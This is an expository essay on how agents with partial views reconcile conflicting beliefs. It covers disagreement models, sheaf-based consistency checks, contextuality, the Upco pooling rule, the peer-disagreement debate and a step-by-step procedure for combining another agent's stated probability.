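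In another of Mailath and Samuelson's examples, the correct probability lies outside that range in every state. The agents' beliefs stay between 50% and 56%, while the pooled evidence supports 12.5%, 25% or 87.5%, depending on the state. An outsider who knows how each agent reasons can sometimes do better than any average of their beliefs. In the two-bit case, she could infer that the event is certain if both say "1/2" and impossible otherwise. But no formula for combining the agents' final beliefs can always match the pooled evidence unless their announcements have revealed all the relevant information.

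Giving one agent more information can make the other's belief less accurate. In Mailath and Samuelson's example, an event can happen only if bits one and two differ, and its probability is then 80% or 40%, depending on a third bit. Agent 1 models all three bits but sees only the first, while agent 2 models the second and third. If agent 2 sees only the second bit, his announcement reveals it, and agent 1 can recognise every case in which the event is impossible. If he also sees the third bit, he announces a probability of 40% or 20%, depending only on the third. Agent 1 then learns the third bit but can no longer work out the second, and her probability is wrong in every state.

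Agents with different models reach similar beliefs under some conditions. One is that their theories are strongly correlated. If one analyst follows profits, the other follows dividends, and profits and dividends always move together, the analysts in effect have the same model. Another is that the models share enough of the important variables. The agents' final beliefs are then very likely to be close, even if each model also contains some strange variables of its own. These beliefs may still be inaccurate if the agents have observed little.

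In large groups, the average belief can come close to the truth even when each member has observed only a few variables. For this to happen, announcements must reveal the relevant information, and most members' models must contain the key variables. With high probability, the average then misses the truth by little more than the proportion of members whose models lack those variables. Those members don't have to change their minds, because the others outnumber them. Mailath and Samuelson conclude that a group needs a common way of interpreting information more than it needs common information.

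### Agents who never change their models

One objection to this account is that the agents never revise their models. In the two-bit case, agent 1 expects the event to happen in half of the cases where she says "1/2", whatever agent 2 says. If she kept a record of those cases, she might find that agent 2 said "0" in ten of them and that the event happened in none of those ten. Her model gives this a probability of about one in a thousand, which should make her wonder what he knows.

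Mailath and Samuelson acknowledge that their agents are dogmatic, but reply that real agents have limited data and an unlimited choice of variables. Many models will fit any set of data perfectly, and an agent can always blame a surprise on something that nobody observed. They also cite Giacomini, Skreta and Turén (2020), who studied 75 professional forecasters' predictions of US inflation for each year from 2007 to 2014. The forecasters appeared to update like Bayesians with different models, and they mostly kept to those models despite disagreeing, though less so in crisis years. This defence is convincing for annual inflation, which produces one result a year, but much weaker for questions that produce frequent results.

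It can be hard to tell whether a disagreement comes from different models or different priors, but the online appendices describe a difference that helps. Agents with different models but a common prior will agree whenever all their models include everything they have observed. If priors can differ without restriction, however, agents may hold almost any finite sequence of conflicting beliefs even when they see exactly the same data.

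The agents can therefore test what caused the conflict by starting again with only the variables that both consider relevant. If they agree, the disputed variables caused the conflict. If they still disagree, they have different priors or at least one has a wrong theory. The two bit-watchers have no variables in common, so both would return to the prior probability of 1/4. They could then sort past cases by each disputed variable in turn to see whether the event's frequency depends on it.

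### The reports fit no state

Three neighbours look at three lamps, A, B and C, each either on or off. One reports that A and B match, another that B and C match, and the third that A and C don't match. Any two of these reports could be true together, but all three cannot, because if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C.

True evidence never rules out the actual state, so when the pooled evidence rules out every state, the agents must have accepted something false. One of the neighbours may have made a mistake, or they may have wrongly assumed that they all looked at the same time, when someone had switched off lamp C between their observations. The contradiction doesn't show where the fault is, since reversing any one of the reports would remove it.

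The fault may also be in how agents translate each other's reports. In one of Heng's examples, three agents record the length of the same beam in different units. One converts 1 metre into 1,000 millimetres. The next divides by 25 instead of 25.4 and gets 40 inches, and the last converts this back into 1.016 metres. Each conversion looks plausible by itself, but no single length fits all three records.

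Robinson (2016), in *Sheaves are the canonical data structure for sensor integration*, gives the example of an airline with one table of passengers' names and flights and another of names and frequent-flier miles. If the airline joins the tables by name, it may combine two people called Bob into a passenger who doesn't exist. Both tables are accurate, but joining them this way relies on the false assumption that a name identifies a single person. Robinson reports that some airlines have this problem.

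### When checking pairs is enough

Comparing reports two at a time is enough to find any conflict if the reports can form a tree in which any variable shared by two reports also appears in every report on the path between them. Heng cites a theorem from database theory by Beeri, Fagin, Maier and Yannakakis for this result. An agent can start with one report, choose values that fit it and work outwards through the tree, because each new report has to fit only the one before it.

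The lamp reports can't form such a tree. In the order AB, BC, CA, the first and last reports mention A but the middle one doesn't. The last report therefore has to be consistent with both of the others at once, which may be impossible. Pairwise checks may miss a contradiction in a loop like this, though not every such loop contains one.

Checking larger groups of reports doesn't solve the problem in general. Suppose ten lamps stand in a ring. Nine reports say that neighbouring lamps match, and one says that they don't. Any nine of the ten reports could be true together, but all ten could not. For reports of this kind, and for reversible translations such as unit conversions, it is enough to follow the links around each independent loop and see whether the result matches the starting point. If the agents are all connected, the number of checks is

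links − agents + 1

The three agents with the beam have three links, so they need only one check.

Heng notes that a contradiction can also stay hidden because agents compare what each considers possible rather than what each believes. In the lamp example, every report allows each lamp to be on or off, so no two reports conflict. If each neighbour had to say which lamps were on, at least two of them would contradict each other about a particular lamp.

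Such contradictions are common in real data. Heng examined the output of programs that match terms between seven vocabularies for describing academic conferences. In 23 of 45 sets of matches from 2018 to 2024, a chain of "same as" links made two different terms in one vocabulary equivalent, although every pairwise comparison looked fine. One chain merged "author" with "author of paper". Heng treats these cases as warnings because two terms in one vocabulary may occasionally mean the same thing.

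A further experiment compared full and partial views of 40 sets of proposed matches, each containing such a conflict. When GPT-6 Sol saw each set in full, it resolved all 40 conflicts. When separate copies each handled one pair of vocabularies, their combined results still contained hidden conflicts in nine cases. A check of the whole network detected all nine, but pairwise checks detected none.

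Repairing the conflicts was harder than finding them. Heng's program alerted every copy involved in a faulty chain, and each copy removed its own link. Together they deleted 47 matches to resolve nine conflicts, although one well-chosen deletion per conflict would have been enough. The average accuracy score fell from 0.796 to 0.774. Agents who discover a contradiction should therefore investigate before anyone withdraws a report, or they may discard good evidence too.

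### Measuring how badly sensors disagree

Suppose several cameras photograph parts of a table. If the photographs match wherever they overlap, exactly one picture of the whole area should agree with all of them. Mathematicians call a system of local observations that always has this property a *sheaf*. Heng points out that the property can fail in two ways. More than one global state may fit the observations, as with Ann and Ben's cellar, or none may fit, as with the lamps.

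Real sensors almost never agree exactly, so Robinson measures how much they disagree. The *consistency radius* is the largest gap between what one report gives for a quantity and what a more comprehensive report implies about it. The radius is zero if all the reports agree exactly.

The radius sets a minimum for how much the data must change to become consistent. If two sensors place the same aircraft 10 km apart, any single position must be at least 5 km from one of their readings. More generally, if converting one kind of report into another magnifies differences by at most a factor K, then

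distance to the nearest consistent state ≥ consistency radius / (1 + K)

Robinson tried this on a simulated search for a crashed airliner. The evidence was a flight plan, radar data, a satellite image and bearings from two radio direction finders. A field office estimated the crash site from the time of the crash and the plane's last known position and velocity. Robinson then looked for the consistent state closest to all the data and compared the resulting estimate with the true site.

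| Errors in the data | Consistency radius | Field office's error | Error after fitting a consistent state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small random errors | 15.7 km | 16.1 km | 2.0 km |
| Random errors and a 2° bias in one direction finder | 11.6 km | 17.3 km | 8.4 km |
| The same bias and a wrong velocity | 152 km | 193 km | 74.4 km |

The radius clearly indicated the wrong velocity but not the biased direction finder. It was smaller with the bias than without it because the random errors also differed between the simulations. It is the largest gap of any kind, so it also depends on how the analyst weighs an error in degrees against one in kilometres. The location of the gaps was more informative, because in the simulation with only the bias, the unusually large gaps all involved the faulty direction finder. Robinson could therefore identify it without knowing the true crash site.

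*A Sheaf Theoretical Approach to Uncertainty Quantification of Heterogeneous Geolocation Information* (2019) applies the same approach to field data from tracking a bear. At one moment the consistency radius was 464.5 metres, set by the gap between a receiver and the GPS unit on the bear. Researchers can see from this which two sensors to examine, but they need other evidence to decide which is wrong.

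Reports can have a radius of zero and still be false. In one of Heng's examples, every agent records a budget of $10,000 after someone has cut it to $5,000, so the records match but all contain the same error.

### Quantum measurements

In quantum physics, reports can fit no common state even when none of them is faulty. Abramsky and Brandenburger (2011), in *The Sheaf-Theoretic Structure Of Non-Locality and Contextuality*, describe an experiment on a pair of particles. Alice makes one of two measurements on her particle, a or a′, and Bob makes one of two on his, b or b′. Each result is 0 or 1. Over many runs, the results differ this often:

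| | Bob measures b | Bob measures b′ |
|---|---|---|
| Alice measures a | Never | 1/4 of the time |
| Alice measures a′ | 1/4 of the time | 3/4 of the time |

The four sets of results agree wherever they overlap, since each measurement gives 0 half the time, whichever measurement the other person chooses. Suppose that every run had a definite result for all four measurements, including the two that nobody made. For a′ to differ from b′, at least one pair of neighbours in the chain a′, b, a, b′ would have to differ. This could happen at most 1/4 + 0 + 1/4, or half, of the time, but the observed figure is 3/4. So no joint probability distribution for the four results can fit the data.

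Quantum mechanics predicts frequencies like these, and experiments have confirmed such predictions. Abramsky and Brandenburger prove that the lack of a joint distribution is exactly what physicists call *contextuality*. *The Topology of Causality* (2023) credits them with uniting two separate lines of research on such results.

The reports can all be correct, because Alice and Bob can't make all four measurements in the same run. The false assumption is that all four results exist together, independently of which measurements they choose. That assumption is safe for lamps, beams and aircraft, so a contradiction between reports about them is a reason to look for a fault.

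## Deciding what to believe while the conflict remains

Agents often have to settle on a belief before they can compare evidence. A distant sensor may transmit a conclusion without the data behind it, and a person may remember what she concluded but not why. An agent that receives such a conclusion has to decide how much to revise its own belief.

### How surprising the conflict is

In the five-cell example, an agent who has seen four black cells is 77% confident that the field is mostly black. Another agent has looked at five different cells. He leans towards white with a probability of 0.317 if the field is mostly black and 0.683 if it is mostly white. Before she hears from him, she should therefore give the following probability to his leaning the other way:

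0.77 × 0.317 + 0.23 × 0.683 = 0.40

Even if all five of her cells were black, she should put it at 36%. A conflict this likely is weak evidence that anyone has made a mistake. If she thought there was a 5% chance that his sensor was broken and gave random answers, discovering the conflict would raise that chance to only 6%.

The conflict is evidence about the field. If she learns only that he leans towards white, her odds are multiplied by 0.317/0.683 and her confidence falls from 77% to 61%. If she had seen only three black cells out of five, her confidence would fall from 60% to 41%. She would then lean towards white too, because three out of five is the smallest possible majority and his may be larger.

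The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on disagreement distinguishes two kinds of peer. Someone is an agent's *likelihood peer* on a question if he is as likely as she is to judge it correctly. He is her *conditional peer* if she also thinks they are equally likely to be right when they disagree. The two agents in the field are likelihood peers, because each leans the right way 68% of the time. But once she has seen four black cells, she should expect to be right in 61% of their conflicts, so he is not her conditional peer, even if she thinks his eyesight is as good as hers.

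### Updating on someone else's belief

If he gives an exact probability, she can treat it like the reading of an instrument:

new odds = her odds × P(his report | mostly black) / P(his report | mostly white)

Suppose that he also says 77%. He must have seen four black cells, which has a probability of 0.259 in a mostly black field and 0.077 in a mostly white one. The ratio is about 3.4. Because he started from even odds, his final odds of a mostly black field equal this ratio, so they measure the strength of his evidence. Multiplying her own odds by 3.4 takes her to 92%, the same probability she would reach by pooling their cells. Averaging their two probabilities would leave her at 77% and ignore his evidence.

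Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, turn this into a general rule, which they call Upco. A credence is a degree of belief. If one agent's credence is p and the other's is q, both should move to

pq / (pq + (1 − p) × (1 − q))

Upco is equivalent to multiplying people's odds, or adding their log-odds when the prior is even. Easwaran and colleagues offer it as a shortcut, and accept that Bayes' rule gives the right answer to anyone who can apply it. Few people can, because they would need a probability for everything the other person might say. With two claims and two other people who round their credences to the nearest tenth, there are more than 300,000 combinations. Upco gives the same answer as Bayes' rule if the probability of hearing someone report a credence of q is proportional to q × h(q) when the claim is true and to (1 − q) × h(q)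 when it is false, where h is any positive function. The two can therefore agree even when the other person nearly always reports a credence close to 50%.

In an example from the philosopher David Christensen, a doctor is 97% confident that a dose is correct, and an equally qualified colleague independently reaches 96%. Averaging would lower the first doctor's confidence, even though the colleague has confirmed her answer. Upco raises it to 99.9%. Averaging also depends on the order in which people speak. If someone at 30% meets a person at 50% and then one at 80%, averaging at each step brings her to 60%, but meeting them in the opposite order brings her to 52.5%. Upco gives 63% either way. Pettigrew and Weisberg's *Jeffrey Pooling* shows that, given some neutral assumptions, Upco is the only way of combining probabilities for which the order makes no difference.

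Upco can go badly wrong when its assumptions fail. If an agent is 80% confident in a claim and hears from two people who are each 60% confident, Upco raises her confidence to 90%. But if those two have already talked and each moved to 69%, Upco raises hers to 95%, because each report now reflects both people's evidence and Upco counts it twice. Halving the log-odds of each 69% report before applying Upco brings her back to 90%.

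She also has to apply the rule to the right question. In another of the paper's examples, two people draw a coin from an urn that contains fair coins and biased coins that land heads two thirds of the time. Each has separate evidence about the mixture, and each gives heads a probability of 60%. Upco would raise this to 69%, but no coin in the urn lands heads more than two thirds of the time. A 60% probability of heads implies a 60% probability that the coin is biased. Applying Upco to that second probability raises it to 69%, which makes the probability of heads 62%.

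### When averaging is defensible

Averaging makes sense when two agents have nearly the same evidence and differ mainly in how they judge it. Suppose both read the same file, and each misjudges the strength of its evidence by an independent random amount. The average of their log-odds then has half the error variance of either one, while adding them would count the file twice.

Many real cases lie between a shared file and separate windows. For two agents with an even prior and normally distributed measurements of equal quality, one formula covers the whole range:

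combined log-odds = (hers + his) / (1 + ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between their measurements given the global state, and 1 + ρ is the design effect for a sample of two. When ρ is zero, the formula is Upco, and as ρ approaches one, it becomes an average of log-odds. The formula also works well for the black and white cells. If two agents are each 77% confident and know that they share three of their five cells but not which three, the formula gives 82%, and the exact answer is 83%.

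If she doesn't know whether he looked at the same cells, his number is evidence about whether he did. Suppose she thinks their windows are equally likely to be identical or entirely separate. He would certainly say 77% if the windows were identical, but only 22% of the time if they were separate. So if he says 77%, she should be 82% sure that he saw the same cells, and her confidence in a mostly black field should rise only to 80%. If he says 23%, she knows his window is separate and should lower her confidence to 50%.

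### Peers who share their evidence

Philosophers have mostly studied disagreement between people who have the same evidence, not conflicts that arise from partial views. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, describes the human condition as one of "imperfect responses to incomplete evidence". Partial views make evidence incomplete, while the debate about people with the same evidence concerns their imperfect responses to it.

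In Christensen's best-known example, friends split a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 each and another gets $45, and they have equally good records at this kind of sum. He concludes that they should now give the two answers roughly equal credence. This response is *conciliatory*, and the general policy behind it is the *equal weight view*. The encyclopedia divides that view into three claims: a peer's disagreement is a reason to think you are mistaken, that reason is as strong as the one your own opinion gives you to think you are right, and you may discount it only on grounds that are independent of the disagreement.

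Without the requirement of independent grounds, anyone could dismiss a critic just for disagreeing. Adam Elga, another defender of the view, points out that someone who took every disagreement as a sign of her friend's error could count up these supposed errors and conclude that she was the better judge, without ever having checked an answer. Track records are a better guide. The encyclopedia imagines two students, Janice and Danny, who have often got different answers to mathematics problems. Each was right in 40% of those cases, and both were wrong in the other 20%. The next time they differ, Danny should be about 40% confident in his own answer until one of them checks it.

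Kelly (2011) objects in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* that the equal weight view makes the original evidence irrelevant once people have reacted to it. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 20%, and one person correctly arrives at 20% while the other arrives at 80%. Both would have to move to 50%, although only one of them had made a mistake. Or suppose the evidence supports 30%, and two people misread it as supporting 70% and 90%. Under the equal weight view, it would be reasonable for both to believe 80%. Upco would do even worse in this case and take them to 95%, because it would treat two misreadings of the same evidence as independent sources.

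On Kelly's *total evidence view*, both the original evidence and the peers' reactions count, and the reactions count for more as the number of independent peers grows. He imagines a mathematician who has found a valid proof and then hears one colleague after another call it unsound. She should become less confident, because she can't be certain that she is the one who reasoned well. A conciliationist can reply that this is little help to the two people at 20% and 80%, since each believes that the original evidence is on their side. Kelly answers that people who reason well can usually recognize this to some degree. Philosophers still disagree about this. As *More Hope for Conciliationism* explains, whether people revise their beliefs or keep them, they seem to ignore some of their total evidence.

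The *steadfast view* goes further and allows people to keep their opinions unchanged. Peter van Inwagen defends it by suggesting that one party may have an insight she can't put into words. Richard Feldman replies that the other party may have one too. In his example, two people with good eyesight look out of a window at the same lawn. One seems to see the dean standing in the middle of it, and the other sees nobody. Neither can share the experience with the other, but both should become much less sure, because two people looking at the same lawn should see the same thing. If they were looking at different lawns, neither would have any reason to doubt what they had seen.

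Partial observation therefore changes which of these arguments apply. The independence requirement still holds, because an agent who dismissed a report for conflicting with her own cells would be counting those cells twice. Splitting the difference generally no longer works, except in symmetrical cases such as 77% and 23%, where Upco also gives 50%. Kelly's objection that the original evidence disappears doesn't apply to an agent who adds the other's evidence to her own. It does apply if she suspects that one of them has misjudged what they saw.

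### Is evidence of evidence always evidence?

Feldman also offered the slogan "evidence of evidence is evidence." If someone has evidence for a claim, then learning that he has it should also support the claim. This idea seems well suited to agents who can hear only each other's conclusions. The five-cell example fits it, since an agent who hears "77%" can infer four black cells.

The slogan does not always hold, however. Learning that a playing card is a club is evidence that it is black, and its being black is evidence that it is the ace of spades, but no club is the ace of spades. A defender can answer that someone who learns the card is a club learns much more than that evidence for the ace of spades exists, and can limit the slogan to people who learn only that such evidence exists.

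This restriction does not rule out a harder case. Ann and Ben each toss a coin that lands heads a quarter of the time, and they consider the claim that exactly one of the two coins landed heads. Ann's coin lands heads, so she gives the claim a probability of 75%. Ben also says "75%", so she can infer that his coin landed heads too. Each has strong evidence for the claim, but their combined evidence refutes it, so Ann should drop from 75% to zero. Upco would instead give 90%. It fails because the two tosses are not independent given the claim. If the claim is true and her coin landed heads, his must have landed tails.

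Feldman (2009) came to argue that the only true general principle about disagreement is that people should believe what their evidence supports. The coins illustrate why, since the same "75%" would be evidence for the claim to someone who hadn't seen Ann's coin.

### Whether evidence permits more than one belief

Suppose two agents pooled all their evidence and still disagreed. Whether one of them must be irrational depends on the *uniqueness thesis*, which holds that for any body of evidence and any claim, only one level of confidence is rational. *Permissivists* deny this, so they allow that the two agents could both be rational.

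Kelly, a permissivist, argues that the equal weight view depends on uniqueness. Suppose one person is 70% confident in a claim and another, with the same evidence, is slightly less confident. If both levels are reasonable, and both people knew this all along, it is hard to see why either should change their confidence when they meet. Kelly also points out that, in Bayesian terms, uniqueness requires a single rational prior and makes any departure from it, however slight, a fault. Even Bayesians who want firm limits on priors rarely go that far.

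Roger White made the best-known case for uniqueness in *Epistemic Permissiveness* (2005). Suppose a juror's evidence permits her to believe either that the defendant is guilty or that he is innocent. Either belief would then be rational, so she could skip weighing the evidence and take a pill that gives her one of the two at random. White argues that if weighing the evidence is a better way to reach the truth than taking the pill, the evidence can't permit both beliefs.

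Miriam Schoenfield replies that a juror with her own standards for weighing evidence has a good reason to refuse the pill, because she thinks those standards tend to lead to the truth, and the pill might give her the belief they oppose. A second juror with different standards has the same reason to keep to his. *An Argument for Uniqueness About Evidential Support* (Dogramaci and Horowitz, 2016) reports that Kelly, Schoenfield and Christopher Meacham all argue that White's case shows at most that one person can't choose freely between two beliefs. It leaves open whether two people may differ, which is the question a lasting conflict raises.

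Dogramaci and Horowitz try to close this gap by asking why people press each other to be rational. They answer that doing so lets people share the work of gathering evidence. If everyone draws the same conclusion from the same evidence, each person can rely on the others' conclusions without seeing the evidence behind them. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) replies that this benefit doesn't require everyone to have the same prior, as long as everyone knows which priors the others used.

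The five-cell field shows that the reply is right. Suppose he started at 20% for a mostly black field and now says 46%. He leans towards white and she is at 77% for black, so they seem to be in conflict. But it would take four black cells to move him from 20% to 46%. If she knows his prior, she can infer those cells and should move up to 92%. If she assumes he started at 50%, she takes his report as slight evidence for white and falls to 74%.

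### Priors that nobody can see

Economists have a similar dispute over the common prior. Robert Aumann defended the assumption that people share a prior by arguing that their probabilities should differ only when their information does. Under that assumption, his theorem rules out disagreement that is common knowledge. Stephen Morris used the theorem to argue against the assumption, reasoning that people who seem rational disagree in public all the time, so they can't all share a prior.

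In *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, Lederman finds a missing premise in Morris's argument. Aumann's proof requires that agents have a common prior and common knowledge of which prior it is, but the usual defence of common priors does not support the second requirement. Lederman shows that without this knowledge, two agents can have the same prior, know each other's probabilities and still disagree.

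An invented case shows how this can happen. Four possible states form a grid. Ann learns which row the actual state is in, and Ben learns which column. The table gives the prior they both in fact hold and marks the states where the claim they are considering is true.

| | Left column | Right column |
|---|---|---|
| Top row | 30%, true | 10%, false |
| Bottom row | 30%, false | 30%, true |

The actual state is top left. Ann gives the claim 0.3/0.4, or 75%, and Ben gives it 0.3/0.6, or 50%. If Ann knew Ben's prior, she would become certain of the claim on hearing his "50%", because he would have said 75% in the right-hand column. But suppose she thinks he is equally likely to have started from another prior, one that leads to 50% in the right-hand column and 75% in the left. His "50%" is then equally likely in either column, so she stays at 75%. If Ben is unsure about her prior in the same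 way, he learns nothing about the row from her "75%". They can repeat their numbers forever, even though they started from the same prior.

In *Public Disagreement*, Sethi and Yildiz (2012) study what happens when people have different priors and may not be able to see each other's. In their model, each person has a prior estimate of some quantity and receives a private signal about it. Everyone then truthfully announces their belief, updates on what they hear and announces again, until no one's belief changes. Each first announcement mixes prior and signal, so if the two count equally, someone who announces 6 may have had a prior of 4 and a signal of 8, or the reverse.

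Listeners who know a speaker's prior can work out her signal from the belief she announces. If they don't know her prior, and people's priors are independent, some information never comes out, however many rounds there are. Later announcements add nothing, because they only combine the first ones in a way that everyone can predict. When a fixed amount of information is spread over a very large group, communication fails almost completely, and people end up about as far apart as their priors were. If the priors are correlated, the information eventually comes out, because the way someone reacts to others' announcements shows what she believes about their priors, and this reveals her own. Working this out takes more rounds, and it requires much more statistical skill than most people have.

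Seeing each other's priors reduces disagreement on average, but not in every case. Suppose Ann has a prior of 4 and a signal of 8, while Ben has a prior of 8 and a signal of 4. Both announce 6. If each expected the other's prior to be about 6, neither would be surprised, and they would seem to agree. If they could see each other's priors, they would recover both signals. Giving equal weight to their own prior and each signal, Ann would then move to 5.3 and Ben to 6.7, revealing a disagreement that their identical announcements had hidden.

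Sethi and Yildiz cite surveys about the murder trial of O.J. Simpson as an example of lasting public disagreement. During jury selection, 54% of white respondents and 10% of black respondents thought he was guilty or probably guilty. After months of televised evidence the figures were 70% and 12%, and after the verdict they were 63% and 15%. The model could explain why the gap lasted, but the surveys can't show whether hidden priors were the reason.

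In *Are Disagreements Honest?*, Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson argue that honest truth-seekers with a common prior would not knowingly disagree. Typical disagreements therefore seem to come partly from priors that favour a person's own reasoning over other people's. People object to such priors when they notice them in others, so Cowen and Hanson conclude that most disagreement is dishonest by the disputants' own standards.

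Lederman's result and the model of Sethi and Yildiz both weaken this conclusion, because they show how people who report their beliefs truthfully can remain in open disagreement. The siblings may differ because they watch different housing markets, even if neither has a flattering prior. The conclusion is more convincing when two people know each other's evidence and starting points, and each blames the conflict on the other's poor judgement without a track record to support this. Someone in that position can ask whether she would accept the same explanation from a stranger.

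### A procedure for agents who can't exchange evidence

An agent who has only her own evidence and another agent's stated probability can proceed as follows.

1. Work out how likely a conflict of this size was before hearing the report. If it was likely, there is no special reason to suspect a fault. If it was very unlikely, check your own sensor and arithmetic as well as the other agent's.
2. Estimate the other agent's prior and subtract its log-odds from the log-odds of the report. What remains is the other agent's evidence. Do the same for your own belief.
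3. Estimate the correlation ρ between the two bodies of evidence, given the global state. Shared sources, neighbouring windows and earlier conversations all raise it.
4. Combine the two:

new log-odds = your prior + (your evidence + other agent's evidence) / (1 + ρ)

5. Before relying on the result, ask whether the two pieces of evidence could mean something different together than they do separately, as with Ann's and Ben's coins. If so, list the possible observations and apply Bayes' rule directly.

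The formula assumes that both agents' evidence is of similar quality. If the other agent has seen everything you have seen and more, and starts from the same prior, it makes sense to adopt that agent's probability instead.

Suppose the agent at 77% started from even odds. The other agent tells her he is at 30%, and she puts ρ at 0.2. If he also started from even odds, she should move to 58%. If he rose to 30% from 20%, his evidence favours a mostly black field, and she should move to 81%. Because her new estimate depends so much on his prior, the most useful thing she can ask him is what he believed before he looked.
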